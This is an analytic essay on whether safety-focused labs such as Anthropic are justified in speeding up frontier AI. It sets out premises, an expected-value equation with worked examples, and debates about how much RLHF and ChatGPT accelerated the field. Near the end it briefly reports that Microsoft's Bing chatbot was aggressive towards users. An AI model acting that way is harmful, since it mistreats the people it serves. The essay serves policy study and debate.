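# Whether accelerating frontier AI development is justified when safety-focused organisations lead

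## The claim and where it came from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Some of the people who run or staff these companies believe that later systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some people who believe this avoid working on frontier AI. Others argue that a developer who takes the danger seriously is justified in building frontier systems, and in building them quickly, because somebody will build them soon anyway and it matters a great deal who does.

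The claim concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument is that if transformative AI is coming within about a decade whatever any one company does, a safety-focused organisation that moves the date forward by a few weeks or months does little harm, and may do a lot of good by being the one to build the decisive systems. A safety-focused organisation here means a developer that names reducing catastrophic AI risk as a main reason for its existence. This definition covers only the company's stated aim, and whether such a company behaves better than its rivals is part of the dispute.

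The people who make this argument see AI arriving a month sooner mainly as a drawback that something else has to outweigh, whereas enthusiasts for faster technology see an extra month of benefits. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, is an example. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Robert Wiblin asked him how far the world was from a rational response to the possible arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence). Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of it, on a scale of 0 to 10, as "probably pretty close to a 0". He is happy for the world to rush ahead with most technologies, but he works at a frontier AI company even though he would like AI to go slower, all else equal.

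### Joining, staying and pushing

People on both sides tend to treat three different activities as one. A company joins the frontier when it can first train systems about as good as the best ones. It stays at the frontier by matching its rivals in each new generation, which takes more and more computing power and therefore money. It pushes the frontier when the best systems arrive sooner than they would have without it.

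Anthropic has at different times joined the frontier and led it. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it after the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. Anthropic was then joining the frontier while taking some care not to push it forward. In October 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had its Mythos-class models in February of that year but made them generally available only in June, and that the delay probably lost it a good part of a lead of several months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduces the message in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The restraint may be to Anthropic's credit, but with a lead of that size the company was doing more than keeping up.

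A reason for one of these activities isn't automatically a reason for another. A researcher who needs to study large models has a reason to join the frontier, but that need alone doesn't give them a reason to be first.

### Anthropic's case for frontier access

In *Core views*, published in March 2023, Anthropic expected AI to have an impact like that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, starting "perhaps in the coming decade". It based this mostly on extrapolation. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and some of Anthropic's founders had worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computation and data. According to a footnote, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, came mostly from using about 250 times more computation. The best models of 2023 used about 50 times more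 than GPT-3, and computation might grow by another factor of around 1,000 over the next five years. From this, Anthropic estimated a chance of more than 10% that broadly human-level AI would arrive within ten years.

The footnote's figure of "more than 10%" is a lower bound, and elsewhere in the essay the company called its general picture of rapid progress more likely than not. A lower bound of 10% is a good reason to prepare for transformative AI, but a rather weak reason to assume it is coming anyway. Anyone who argues that speeding up development has little downside because the technology is nearly here needs a much firmer forecast than the footnote gives.

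Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models in particular:

- Some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, so that smaller models would give researchers nothing to study.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge.
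- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, since the models they worry about are future ones.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic thought it had to develop its own models because interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require more access than a customer gets to another company's system. This is a persuasive argument that safety researchers need the model itself, but a less persuasive one that they need another company, because those at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could already work on their employers' models. The case for another company rests on Anthropic's further view that the work needs an institution that has large models, puts safety first, and knows how to get new safety research into real systems fast.

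The essay is open about the cost. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and also that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. Partly for this reason it generally didn't publish its work on raising capabilities. All of this supports staying close to the frontier. It gives much less support to being out in front, since a model that matches the best available one serves most of the research equally well. (There is one exception: whoever reaches a new level of capability first also gets the first chance to see its dangers.)

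### Karnofsky's careful lab

Karnofsky made a broader strategic case in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), two years before he joined Anthropic. He described four kinds of intervention that would each help a little even if they succeeded only a little: research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), standards and monitoring, information security, and a successful, careful AI lab. He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and that she owned significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

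Karnofsky thought that a lab that was only moderately competitive, but considerably more concerned about alignment than its peers, could earn money and spend it on safety work. It could try out governance and security practices for other labs to copy, which is far easier than inventing them. It could also give people who shared its concerns experience and credibility to take into government or other companies. He thought it could do all this with little effect on the speed of the field, "simply by not releasing anything that's more advanced than what other labs have released", and could still make big profits.

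He then imagined the lab gaining a lead of several months over everyone else. It could use that time to have roughly human-level AI systems work on alignment, or on demonstrations of the danger if alignment research by AI proved infeasible.

The two pictures are hard to reconcile. The modest lab adds little to the pace of development because it never goes first, while the very successful lab is valuable because it is months ahead. A company can be both only if it builds ahead of its rivals but keeps its releases level with theirs, which is difficult for a business that depends on sales and investment.

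Karnofsky himself called helping AI labs the "trickiest and highest-downside intervention on my list". He wrote that a lab can do almost unlimited harm and that outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will. He also conceded that, until the systems are actually dangerous, those leaders can nearly always say they must move as fast as possible today to stay relevant and do good later. This is awkward because a sincere company and an insincere one would give the same explanation for their speed.

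In response to the charge that anyone who helps a lab is part of the problem, Karnofsky granted that a world where many people help seems worse than one where almost nobody does. But he didn't think the better world was achievable, since most of the people pushing AI forward don't believe in the risk, or don't care, and won't leave just because the worried ones do.

Karnofsky told Wiblin that he thinks the prisoner's dilemma explains almost nothing about AI. Many people see the AI race as one, in which every player would prefer that all of them slow down but each speeds up for fear of the others. If Anthropic dropped out, Karnofsky said, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", mostly from the loss of talent. He would welcome that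 slowing but still thinks the overall result would be bad. He is making an informed guess without measurements, and he says he is "not exactly a neutral party".

### Four positions on acceleration

Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker mapped the disagreement in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. They count as acceleration anything that brings transformative AI closer, and they look mainly at acceleration that comes as a by-product of safety work. They found four positions, in rising order of tolerance. (AGI in the table means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

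| Position | Reasoning | What makes it more plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is always bad | AGI might be terrible, so anything that brings it closer does harm | Alignment is very hard; research results leak; AGI is near |
| Acceleration is tolerable as a side effect | Safety work on the best models will sometimes solve problems that nobody else has solved; at best, the aligned models are also the best performers and everyone adopts them | Alignment is easier than people feared, or gets easier with larger models; users care mostly about performance |
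| Acceleration can be the price of control | Careful developers who hold the key technology can decide who gets access to it | Other developers are reckless; access gives leverage over them; an unstable actor might otherwise get there first |
| Acceleration is good | Once people know how to align AI, sooner is better | Confidence that the open questions have answers, or will have them in time |

Hobbhahn and Räuker noted that the vast majority of effective altruists reject the view that acceleration is good in itself, but found no clear favourite among the other views. They thought that if everyone in AI worked on alignment, avoiding acceleration would be the obvious default. The case for tolerating it rests entirely on the presence of developers who don't care much about safety. The claim about safety-focused organisations combines the side-effect position, where a company speeds up the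 field by accident while studying its models, with the control position, where it speeds up the field in order to be first. Much confusion comes from switching between the two.

They think short timelines count against acceleration, because losing any time matters when little remains. Defenders of the fast, careful developer argue the opposite, that a month hardly matters because AI is nearly here. Which side is right depends on what people would do with the month.

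They also doubted that a developer can keep an advance to itself. Methods leak, and just learning that something is feasible can prompt other people to work on it. They cited EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open model similar to GPT-3, which claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened the moment the paper came out. The figure is obviously a guess, and it concerns a published paper, so a lab that says nothing gives less away. But it suggests that withholding the model, as Karnofsky's careful lab would, protects less than one might hope if the results get out. Hobbhahn and Räuker even compared building stronger models just to test safety techniques with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

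### The premises in order

Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. Transformative AI is near, probably within about a decade.
2. Other developers will build it whether or not the careful one takes part.
3. One more careful developer adds little to the speed of the field.
4. That developer handles the risk better than whoever would otherwise be in its place.
5. Its presence makes the other developers safer too.

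"Others will build it regardless" does not imply "one more developer adds little speed", because rivals could be certain to build it and still take a year longer without the extra competition. The two premises about benefits are also more independent than they look. A company might do good by example even if it has no lead, or by being first even if nobody imitates it. Anthropic puts a lot of weight on example, which it describes as a "race to the top", meaning competition in which one developer's safety practices induce rivals to adopt them.

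The premises are harder to maintain together when a company pushes the frontier than when it joins it. A newcomer that keeps level with its rivals adds little speed but has little say over the decisive systems, while a leader gains influence but weakens the premise about speed. Amodei (2026) acknowledges this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that it still works to some extent from behind. The case for pushing therefore depends on how much more good a company can do from first place than from a close second, and Anthropic has not always been consistent on that point. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, complained about, among other things, an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz's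 summary of the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei agreed that this could have been handled better.

### Who holds the claim, and who rejects it

Amodei accepts most of the premises but rejects the strongest form of the conclusion. He writes that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and by the autumn of 2026 he was calling for the whole field to slow down. Some critics instead infer Anthropic's strategy from its conduct. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets the real plan as a race to build the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, followed by a pause in which it uses its lead to do alignment research. CA23 judges the plan deeply flawed, but lists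 several points in its favour, including that it is one of very few fully laid-out plans and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The writer Scott Alexander came closer to defending the bold form in late 2026, though only as a second choice. He argued against a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which holds that worried companies should stop, and worried employees should quit, whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander would most like a global pause but doubts it will happen, and fears that SURA would ruin the fallback. Vitalik Buterin describes that fallback, "plan C", in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under plan C, the good companies accelerate as fast as they can, build the dangerous system with as much lead time as possible, work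 on its safety, and release it just before less careful rivals overtake them.

Buterin objects that in practice this is the same plan as the openly nationalistic one, in which we are the good guys and so should get there first. Anyone who thinks well of themselves can reason this way. Mowshowitz argues that people helping to make something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He also objects to Amodei's milder version. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic runs a race to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and draws its rivals into both races.

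Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, has no confident view on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects to how Alexander framed the choice. A frontier lab could announce that it has stopped capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start training again if nobody follows. Karnofsky's thought experiments don't cover that option, because in them the worried people leave the field for good.

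## The expected-value calculation

Defenders of the careful frontier developer usually make their case in words, which makes it easy to count a benefit twice or to forget a cost. Their premises fit into a single equation. It is a reconstruction, and none of the people named so far has put the argument in this form:

change in the probability of catastrophe = s·c + e − Δq·g − u

A positive result means the organisation has made catastrophe more likely. The result is in percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 21% is one point.

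| Term | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| s | Speed-up: how much earlier transformative AI arrives because of the organisation | Months |
| c | Cost of a month: the rise in the probability of catastrophe for each month of preparation lost | Points per month |
| e | Race effect: the added risk when rivals cut safety work to keep up | Points |
| Δq | Gain in leadership: the rise in the probability that the organisation builds the decisive systems | A probability (5 points is 0.05) |
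| g | Risk gap: the probability of catastrophe if another developer leads, minus the probability if this one does | Points |
| u | Influence on others: the fall in overall risk because other developers become safer | Points |

The harm from lost preparation, s·c, is months lost multiplied by points of risk per month. It assumes that people use the time before transformative AI arrives to lower the risk, through safety research, better security or new laws, so each lost month loses that month's progress. The benefit of leadership, Δq·g, is also a product, because a difference in care between developers matters only if it affects who builds the decisive systems. This term is therefore zero for a very careful company with no chance of leading, and for a leader that is no more careful than its rivals.

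The equation includes only catastrophe and leaves out the benefits AI might bring sooner, such as medical treatments. Someone who values those benefits highly enough could accept a small rise in risk to get them.

### A worked example

In an online argument about Anthropic's strategy, one participant asked what would follow if someone at the company estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe from Anthropic building AGI and a 30% risk from another company building it. Both figures are hypothetical, and they differ by 15 percentage points.

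The rest of the example uses invented numbers. Suppose the company brings transformative AI forward by three months, each lost year of preparation adds 2 points of risk, and the extra speed raises the company's chance of building the decisive systems from 20% to 25%. The calculation leaves out the race effect and the influence on others for now. The lost preparation adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points of risk, and the company's higher chance of leading removes 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points. Overall, the risk falls by 0.25 points.

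Now suppose that each lost year of preparation adds 5 points of risk. The lost preparation then adds 1.25 points, the benefit is still 0.75, and the net risk rises by 0.5. The break-even value is 3 points a year.

In the final case, the rate is again 2 points a year, but rivals respond to their faster competitor by cutting some of their safety testing, which adds 0.5 points. Acceleration now adds 1 point of risk in total, for a net increase of 0.25 points.

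| Cost of a lost year | Lost preparation | Race effect | Benefit of leadership | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | +0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 5 points | +1.25 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| 2 points | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

A race effect of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the answer, and it's hard to see how anybody could detect an effect that small on the probability of something that has never happened.

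The other terms have break-even values too. With a lost year at 2 points and no race effect, the company does more harm than good if the speed-up exceeds 4.5 months, if the gain in leadership is less than about 3.3 points, or if the risk gap is less than 10 points. These thresholds are all within a factor of two of the numbers in the example, and few people would claim to know the real values that precisely.

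The margins are small because the world loses three months of preparation in every case, while the company's greater care helps only in the 5 cases out of 100 in which its extra speed changes who leads.

The calculation needs an estimate of how much risk a lost year adds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He gave no figure, and "seriously wrong" may cover more than catastrophe as defined here. If two extra years cut the risk from 20% to 10%, for example, each year would be worth 5 percentage points. A company that believed this would need much more favourable values for the other terms in the equation to justify a three-month speed-up.

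With a 20% chance that the company leads, the total risk in the example starts at 27%, and the speed-up lowers it to 26.75% in the favourable version. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be insufficient. Both could be true here, since the risk falls but stays above 26%. Some people reject this kind of calculation altogether because they think nobody may impose such a risk on everyone else, even to lower it slightly. The usual answer is that refusing to take part doesn't remove the risk if other companies carry on.

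### The terms affect each other

So far the example has treated the six terms as separate numbers, but changing one of them often changes another.

The risk gap has to cover the danger to the whole world, including from systems that other developers build later. If Anthropic builds AGI safely in March and a careless rival builds its own in September, Anthropic's care reduces that danger only if Anthropic uses the six months to make the rival's system less dangerous. Being first might still help a lot, by shaping what people first use the technology for and what rules governments write. But if later developers bring back half of the extra danger, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 7.5, the benefit of leadership falls to about 0.38 points, and the favourable version of the example becomes unfavourable.

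The gap also depends on whom the company displaces. The 30% figure for "some other company" covers developers that may differ greatly. A company that speeds up is most likely to overtake its nearest competitor, which may be fairly careful too. If that competitor's risk is 20%, the gap is only 5 points, and the gain in leadership removes 0.25 points of risk instead of 0.75.

Amodei argues that AI development doesn't carry a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the systems. He is surely right, but this means the company's 15% risk may not hold if it speeds up. Suppose it gains its three months partly by shortening its own tests, and its risk rises from 15% to 18%. The extra risk applies in every case where the company leads, including those where it would have led anyway. A 25% chance of leading at 18% risk, with a 75% chance that somebody else leads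 at 30%, gives a total risk of 27%, the same as at the start of the example. The three-point increase cancels the whole benefit of the company's greater chance of leading, and the harm from lost preparation is additional.

Influencing other developers looks more promising. If they lead in 75% of cases and their risk falls from 30% to 29%, the overall risk falls by 0.75 percentage points, as much as the company achieved in the example by raising its own chance of leading by 5 points. Amodei describes one way this might happen. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that candidates may praise a practice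 to show that they'd fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters for recruiting.

Even if the influence is large, only the part that comes from going faster belongs in the calculation, because the company would have some influence if it just stayed level with its rivals. Influence also narrows the risk gap. The more safety practices rivals copy, the less it matters who leads, and if they copied all of them it would hardly matter at all. So someone who is very optimistic about the race to the top has less reason to care whether the safety-focused company leads.

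A further problem arises if several companies make the same calculation. Three developers might each be convinced that they are 15 points safer than the others, and each expect to lower the risk by 0.25 points by bringing transformative AI forward by three months. If all three do so and the speed-ups add together, the world loses nine months of preparation, which raises the risk by 1.5 points, while their chances of leading stay roughly the same because their gains cancel out. Buterin complains that anyone who thinks well of themselves can reason this way, and the example shows how much risk that could add when several developers do.

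### What a near date adds

The argument also relies on the forecast that transformative AI will arrive within about a decade. Some forecasts are now much shorter. According to Semafor, Amodei argued in January 2026 that powerful, world-transforming AI could be two years away. A near date can help the argument because acceleration may then bring AI forward only slightly, today's leaders may be more likely to build the decisive systems, and better plans may take too long to carry out.

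If rivals are already investing heavily and transformative AI is near, one more company can't bring it forward by much. Suppose a company makes the whole field 5% faster from now on. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, it comes almost six months sooner, but if it would otherwise arrive in two years, it comes only about five weeks sooner. This comparison assumes the company speeds up the field by the same percentage in both cases.

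The percentage may not stay the same. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at helping to build the next generation. A company with the best systems for that work could have an unusually large effect on the pace. In November, a group claimed that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). That claim covers only Anthropic's own pace and doesn't show how much the company speeds up everyone else.

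The forecast is also weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters extrapolate from trends that Anthropic has contributed to, both through its own models and through the spending of competitors who wanted to match them. A forecast of AI within a decade therefore doesn't show when AI would arrive without Anthropic.

Even a small speed-up may be harmful if the months just before transformative AI are the most useful ones for safety work. In the example of the 5% faster field, the company brings transformative AI forward by five times as much when it is ten years away as when it is two years away. But if a month of preparation is five times as valuable when AI is two years away, the speed-up does the same harm in both cases. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 and makes a lot of sense now.

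A company that leads AI development today could be irrelevant in twenty years, but if the critical period is only two years away, the decisive developer is probably one of the companies already at the front. Short timelines therefore make a place at the front more valuable, which strengthens the case for joining the frontier and staying there.

A near date does less to support going faster, because the calculation depends on the *change* in the chance of leading, and a near date raises the chances of all the current leaders, careful or not. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that the main American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Anthropic estimates its distance from the big Chinese developers at six to twelve months. With gaps this small between American companies, a three-month speed-up might well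 change the order, but a rival's three-month speed-up might then change it back. This could happen several times in two years.

The same figures also bear on which company the careful one would displace. If the careful company slips by a month or two, the likely new leader is another large American company. A company can lose first place to an American rival without losing it to a Chinese one, though defenders of speed often have China in mind, and Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is even bigger than Amodei does, and that there are ways to manage the worry about China. A near date may therefore increase the gain in leadership but reduce the risk gap, because the alternative leader is an established company instead of an unknown and reckless newcomer.

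It would perhaps be best for an international project or a well-regulated industry to build transformative AI. But if either would take fifteen years to set up and the technology is coming in five, the realistic choice is between the existing companies, and it makes sense to support the most careful one.

This works against plans that need a long time, but some useful plans don't. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, OpenAI had made the same commitment, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. Mowshowitz points out that the companies were not yet giving the full access they had promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. None of these steps puts a binding limit on training. Still, a lot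 changed in about two months, so whether there is time for an alternative depends on which alternative is meant.

A shortage of time would also support Hobbhahn and Räuker's view that each lost month then matters more.

All of this support also depends on the forecast being right. If transformative AI is twenty years away, a company that makes the field 5% faster brings it forward by more than eleven months. Today's leaders may not be around by then to benefit, and there would have been time to build something better.

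### Better than what?

Amodei describes Anthropic's founding idea as reducing the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This is a natural standard for judging whether the company has been good for the world, but the wrong one for deciding what it should do next, because not existing is only one of its options and probably not the best.

Going faster should be compared with the organisation's best alternative, rather than with the organisation not existing. If the company didn't exist and another developer always led, the risk in the example would be 30%, leaving aside any effect of its absence on the date. The risk in the favourable version is 26.75%, which is 3.25 points lower. But 3 of those points come from the 20% chance of leading that the company had before it sped up, and going faster adds only 0.25. If the company could instead lower the risk by 0.4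 points by keeping its old pace and putting the extra effort into safety research, going faster would be 0.15 points worse than that alternative, even though it would still be 3.25 points better than the company not existing.

Comparing the current world with one without Anthropic requires assumptions about where its staff would go. Some would probably join its competitors while others did safety research elsewhere. The comparison is therefore between different uses of their time.

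One alternative is to do safety research without further frontier training. The usual objection is that researchers need the best models, as Anthropic argued in 2023. But Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, a company that already has such models could study them for quite a while before it needed better ones. It would lose revenue and perhaps influence, and it would eventually miss problems that arise only in more capable systems. How soon it would start to miss them matters a lot, and the 2023 argument doesn't establish when.

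Advocacy is another alternative. Its defenders can point out that a company that refuses to build dangerous systems has fewer conflicts of interest when it calls for rules. Its critics reply that governments pay more attention to a company that is building the technology. The critics may be right, but a company with a strong position already has most of that attention, so they would need to show that moving faster would give it more influence.

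Working for a joint slowdown is perhaps the most interesting alternative because it avoids the central trade-off. A company that slows down alone gains time for preparation but may lose its place, whereas a joint slowdown gives all the leading companies that time without changing their order. Amodei similarly writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

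The equation gives a rough idea of how much a company would have to raise the chance of a joint slowdown to do as much good as by going faster. If a year of preparation lowers the risk by 2 points, a company that raises the chance of a one-year joint slowdown by 12.5 percentage points lowers the risk by 0.25 points, as much as the fast company does in the favourable version of the example. If a year lowers the risk by 5 points, the same work lowers it by about 0.6 points, while going faster raises it by 0.5. So the more a year of preparation lowers the risk, the more good this work does, and the better it compares with acceleration.

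It is unclear whether one company can raise the chance of a slowdown by that much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The company said its research institute would work with others on the systems needed for a credible slowdown, but gave no specifics. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Amodei also accepts that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

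A company can also build frontier systems and work for a slowdown at the same time, so the choice is often how fast to go while doing both. Anthropic, for example, postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a new model and using it for research on the next one's capabilities, and moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Dima reports that Anthropic would review the delay in January and might extend it.

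The same arithmetic works for a decision like this. If the delay pushed back transformative AI by the full six weeks, it would lower the risk by 0.25 points, at 2 points a year. With a risk gap of 15 points, the delay would be worthwhile unless it reduced Anthropic's chance of building the decisive systems by more than about 1.7 points. If rivals kept going and the date moved by only two weeks, the delay would lower the risk by about 0.08 points, and a reduction of little more than half a point in Anthropic's chance would cancel that benefit. Any extra safety from the work Anthropic did during the delay would also count in favour of delaying.

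An organisation should leave an alternative out of the comparison only if it would fail even if tried. If unwillingness to try were enough, any company could justify going faster by refusing to consider anything else. Anthropic, for example, recently listed on the stock exchange, and turning a public company into a research institute would be hard, but difficulty alone is not a reason to exclude that option.

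## How much one organisation speeds up the field

Nobody can measure the speed-up, s, because that would require observing a world in which the organisation had gone slower or never existed. People's guesses range from a few days to several months.

The company that builds transformative AI first brings the date forward by its lead over its nearest rival, plus any time it saved that rival. Suppose a company finishes three months ahead. Without it, the rival would have been first, at least three months later. If the rival also worked faster because of the company, perhaps by copying its methods, and would otherwise have needed another month, the total speed-up is four months. A company that comes second affects the date only by speeding up whoever comes first.

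A company that pushes the frontier therefore directly affects when the decisive system arrives, while one that only keeps level does not. This is awkward for Karnofsky's careful lab, because the lead it would like to spend on alignment is also the time by which it could bring that date forward. The lead causes no acceleration if the lab stops short of the decisive system and waits, but all of it counts as acceleration if the lab carries on.

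The effect on other developers is harder to estimate. A company can speed them up by publishing methods, proving that something works, selling products that attract investment, and training people who leave to found competitors. Recently, AI systems have begun to help build their successors.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

The best-known dispute about a published method concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought more ambitious alignment methods would need it. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, and some people in the safety community concluded that an alignment researcher had helped make language models profitable.

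Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. RLHF would become more important over time, but it would also become more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He expected safety research to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding people to the same problems brings diminishing returns.

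In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, because 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. At 2 points of risk for each lost year, as in the worked example, four days would add about 0.02 points.

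Christiano was judging his own work, so it is reasonable to trust his guess somewhat less. Even if the guess is right, it is weak evidence about a frontier company, because he was defending safety research that helps capabilities by accident, whereas a frontier company improves them on purpose. He seems to have seen this difference, since he wrote in the comments under the post that the big argument for a negative impact came from safety-motivated people helping to train language models, not from RLHF.

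Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work couldn't have done much good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that most work in science and engineering has its effect this way. His answer is sensible, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. A company can't easily claim that the world got its safety research a year early while its capability research would have appeared just as soon without it. It could argue that more people compete to improve capabilities, so somebody else would have filled that gap sooner than the gap in safety research. This is probably true, but how much sooner depends on the period and the idea.

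### Would somebody else have done it?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano from the alignment company Conjecture (2023), argued that a market finds every good idea quickly only when many well-informed people compete to find it. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and they were under little commercial pressure. An idea that seemed obvious to one of them might have gone unused for a long time.

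This seems right about 2017. It is less convincing about 2026, when several rich companies employ large teams to look for the next improvement.

Conjecture also argued that a small early step has large consequences later, because progress is roughly exponential until a line of research runs out. In its hypothetical graph, a slight early improvement leads to a much earlier lethal system. The effect on the date is smaller than such a graph suggests. Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles every year, and somebody discovers a trick that raises it by 5% overnight. The field would have needed about 26 days to gain 5% without the trick, so it now reaches every later level about 26 days sooner, even though the gap between capability with and without the trick keeps growing.

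If capability grows in proportion to e^(rt), a one-off improvement by a factor of 1 + ε makes every later level of capability arrive ln(1 + ε)/r sooner. The formula doesn't include the date of the improvement, so under steady exponential growth an early improvement saves no more time than a late one of the same size.

A lasting increase in the rate of growth is much more serious. In the earlier example, a 5% increase saved almost six months over ten years. Conjecture's worry is therefore more justified for anything that permanently brings more money, people or better tools into the field than for a single method. The dispute about ChatGPT was largely about whether it had done this or had only contributed a single method.

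### What ChatGPT changed

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected to Christiano's account in the comments on his post. Habryka thought that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, that its success was mostly due to RLHF, and that its effect was comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that RLHF had made only a modest difference, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant anyone could easily use, at a time when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

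Habryka later saw support for his view in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was so aggressive towards users that he considered it commercially unviable. He took it as an example of a chatbot without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

The two then tried to quantify their disagreement. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that 2–5% more total investment could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

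Christiano didn't show a calculation, but his estimate is about right if the money is a one-time increase in investment. If investment doubles every year, it would have grown by the same 2–5% within 10 to 26 days without the extra money. Researchers and ideas also matter and don't increase at the same rate, so one to two weeks is reasonable. If the extra money instead made the whole field 2–5% faster for ten years, it would speed up progress by roughly two to six months.

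Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly towards AGI, so each dollar mattered three to five times as much as an ordinary dollar of AI investment. That alone would raise Christiano's estimate from 1–2 weeks to 3–10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and he expected the new investment to attract more. Apart from any change in the date, he also worried about the number of companies it would bring into the field.

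A similar argument about Anthropic took place under Karnofsky's *Playbook* in 2023. A critic thought that hardly anyone except Anthropic was close to OpenAI in deployed capability, so OpenAI could have taken its time if Anthropic hadn't existed. The critic guessed that over the previous nine months, Anthropic's existence had led to two significant new product features and shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months. Most of this estimate was based on the critic's belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic.

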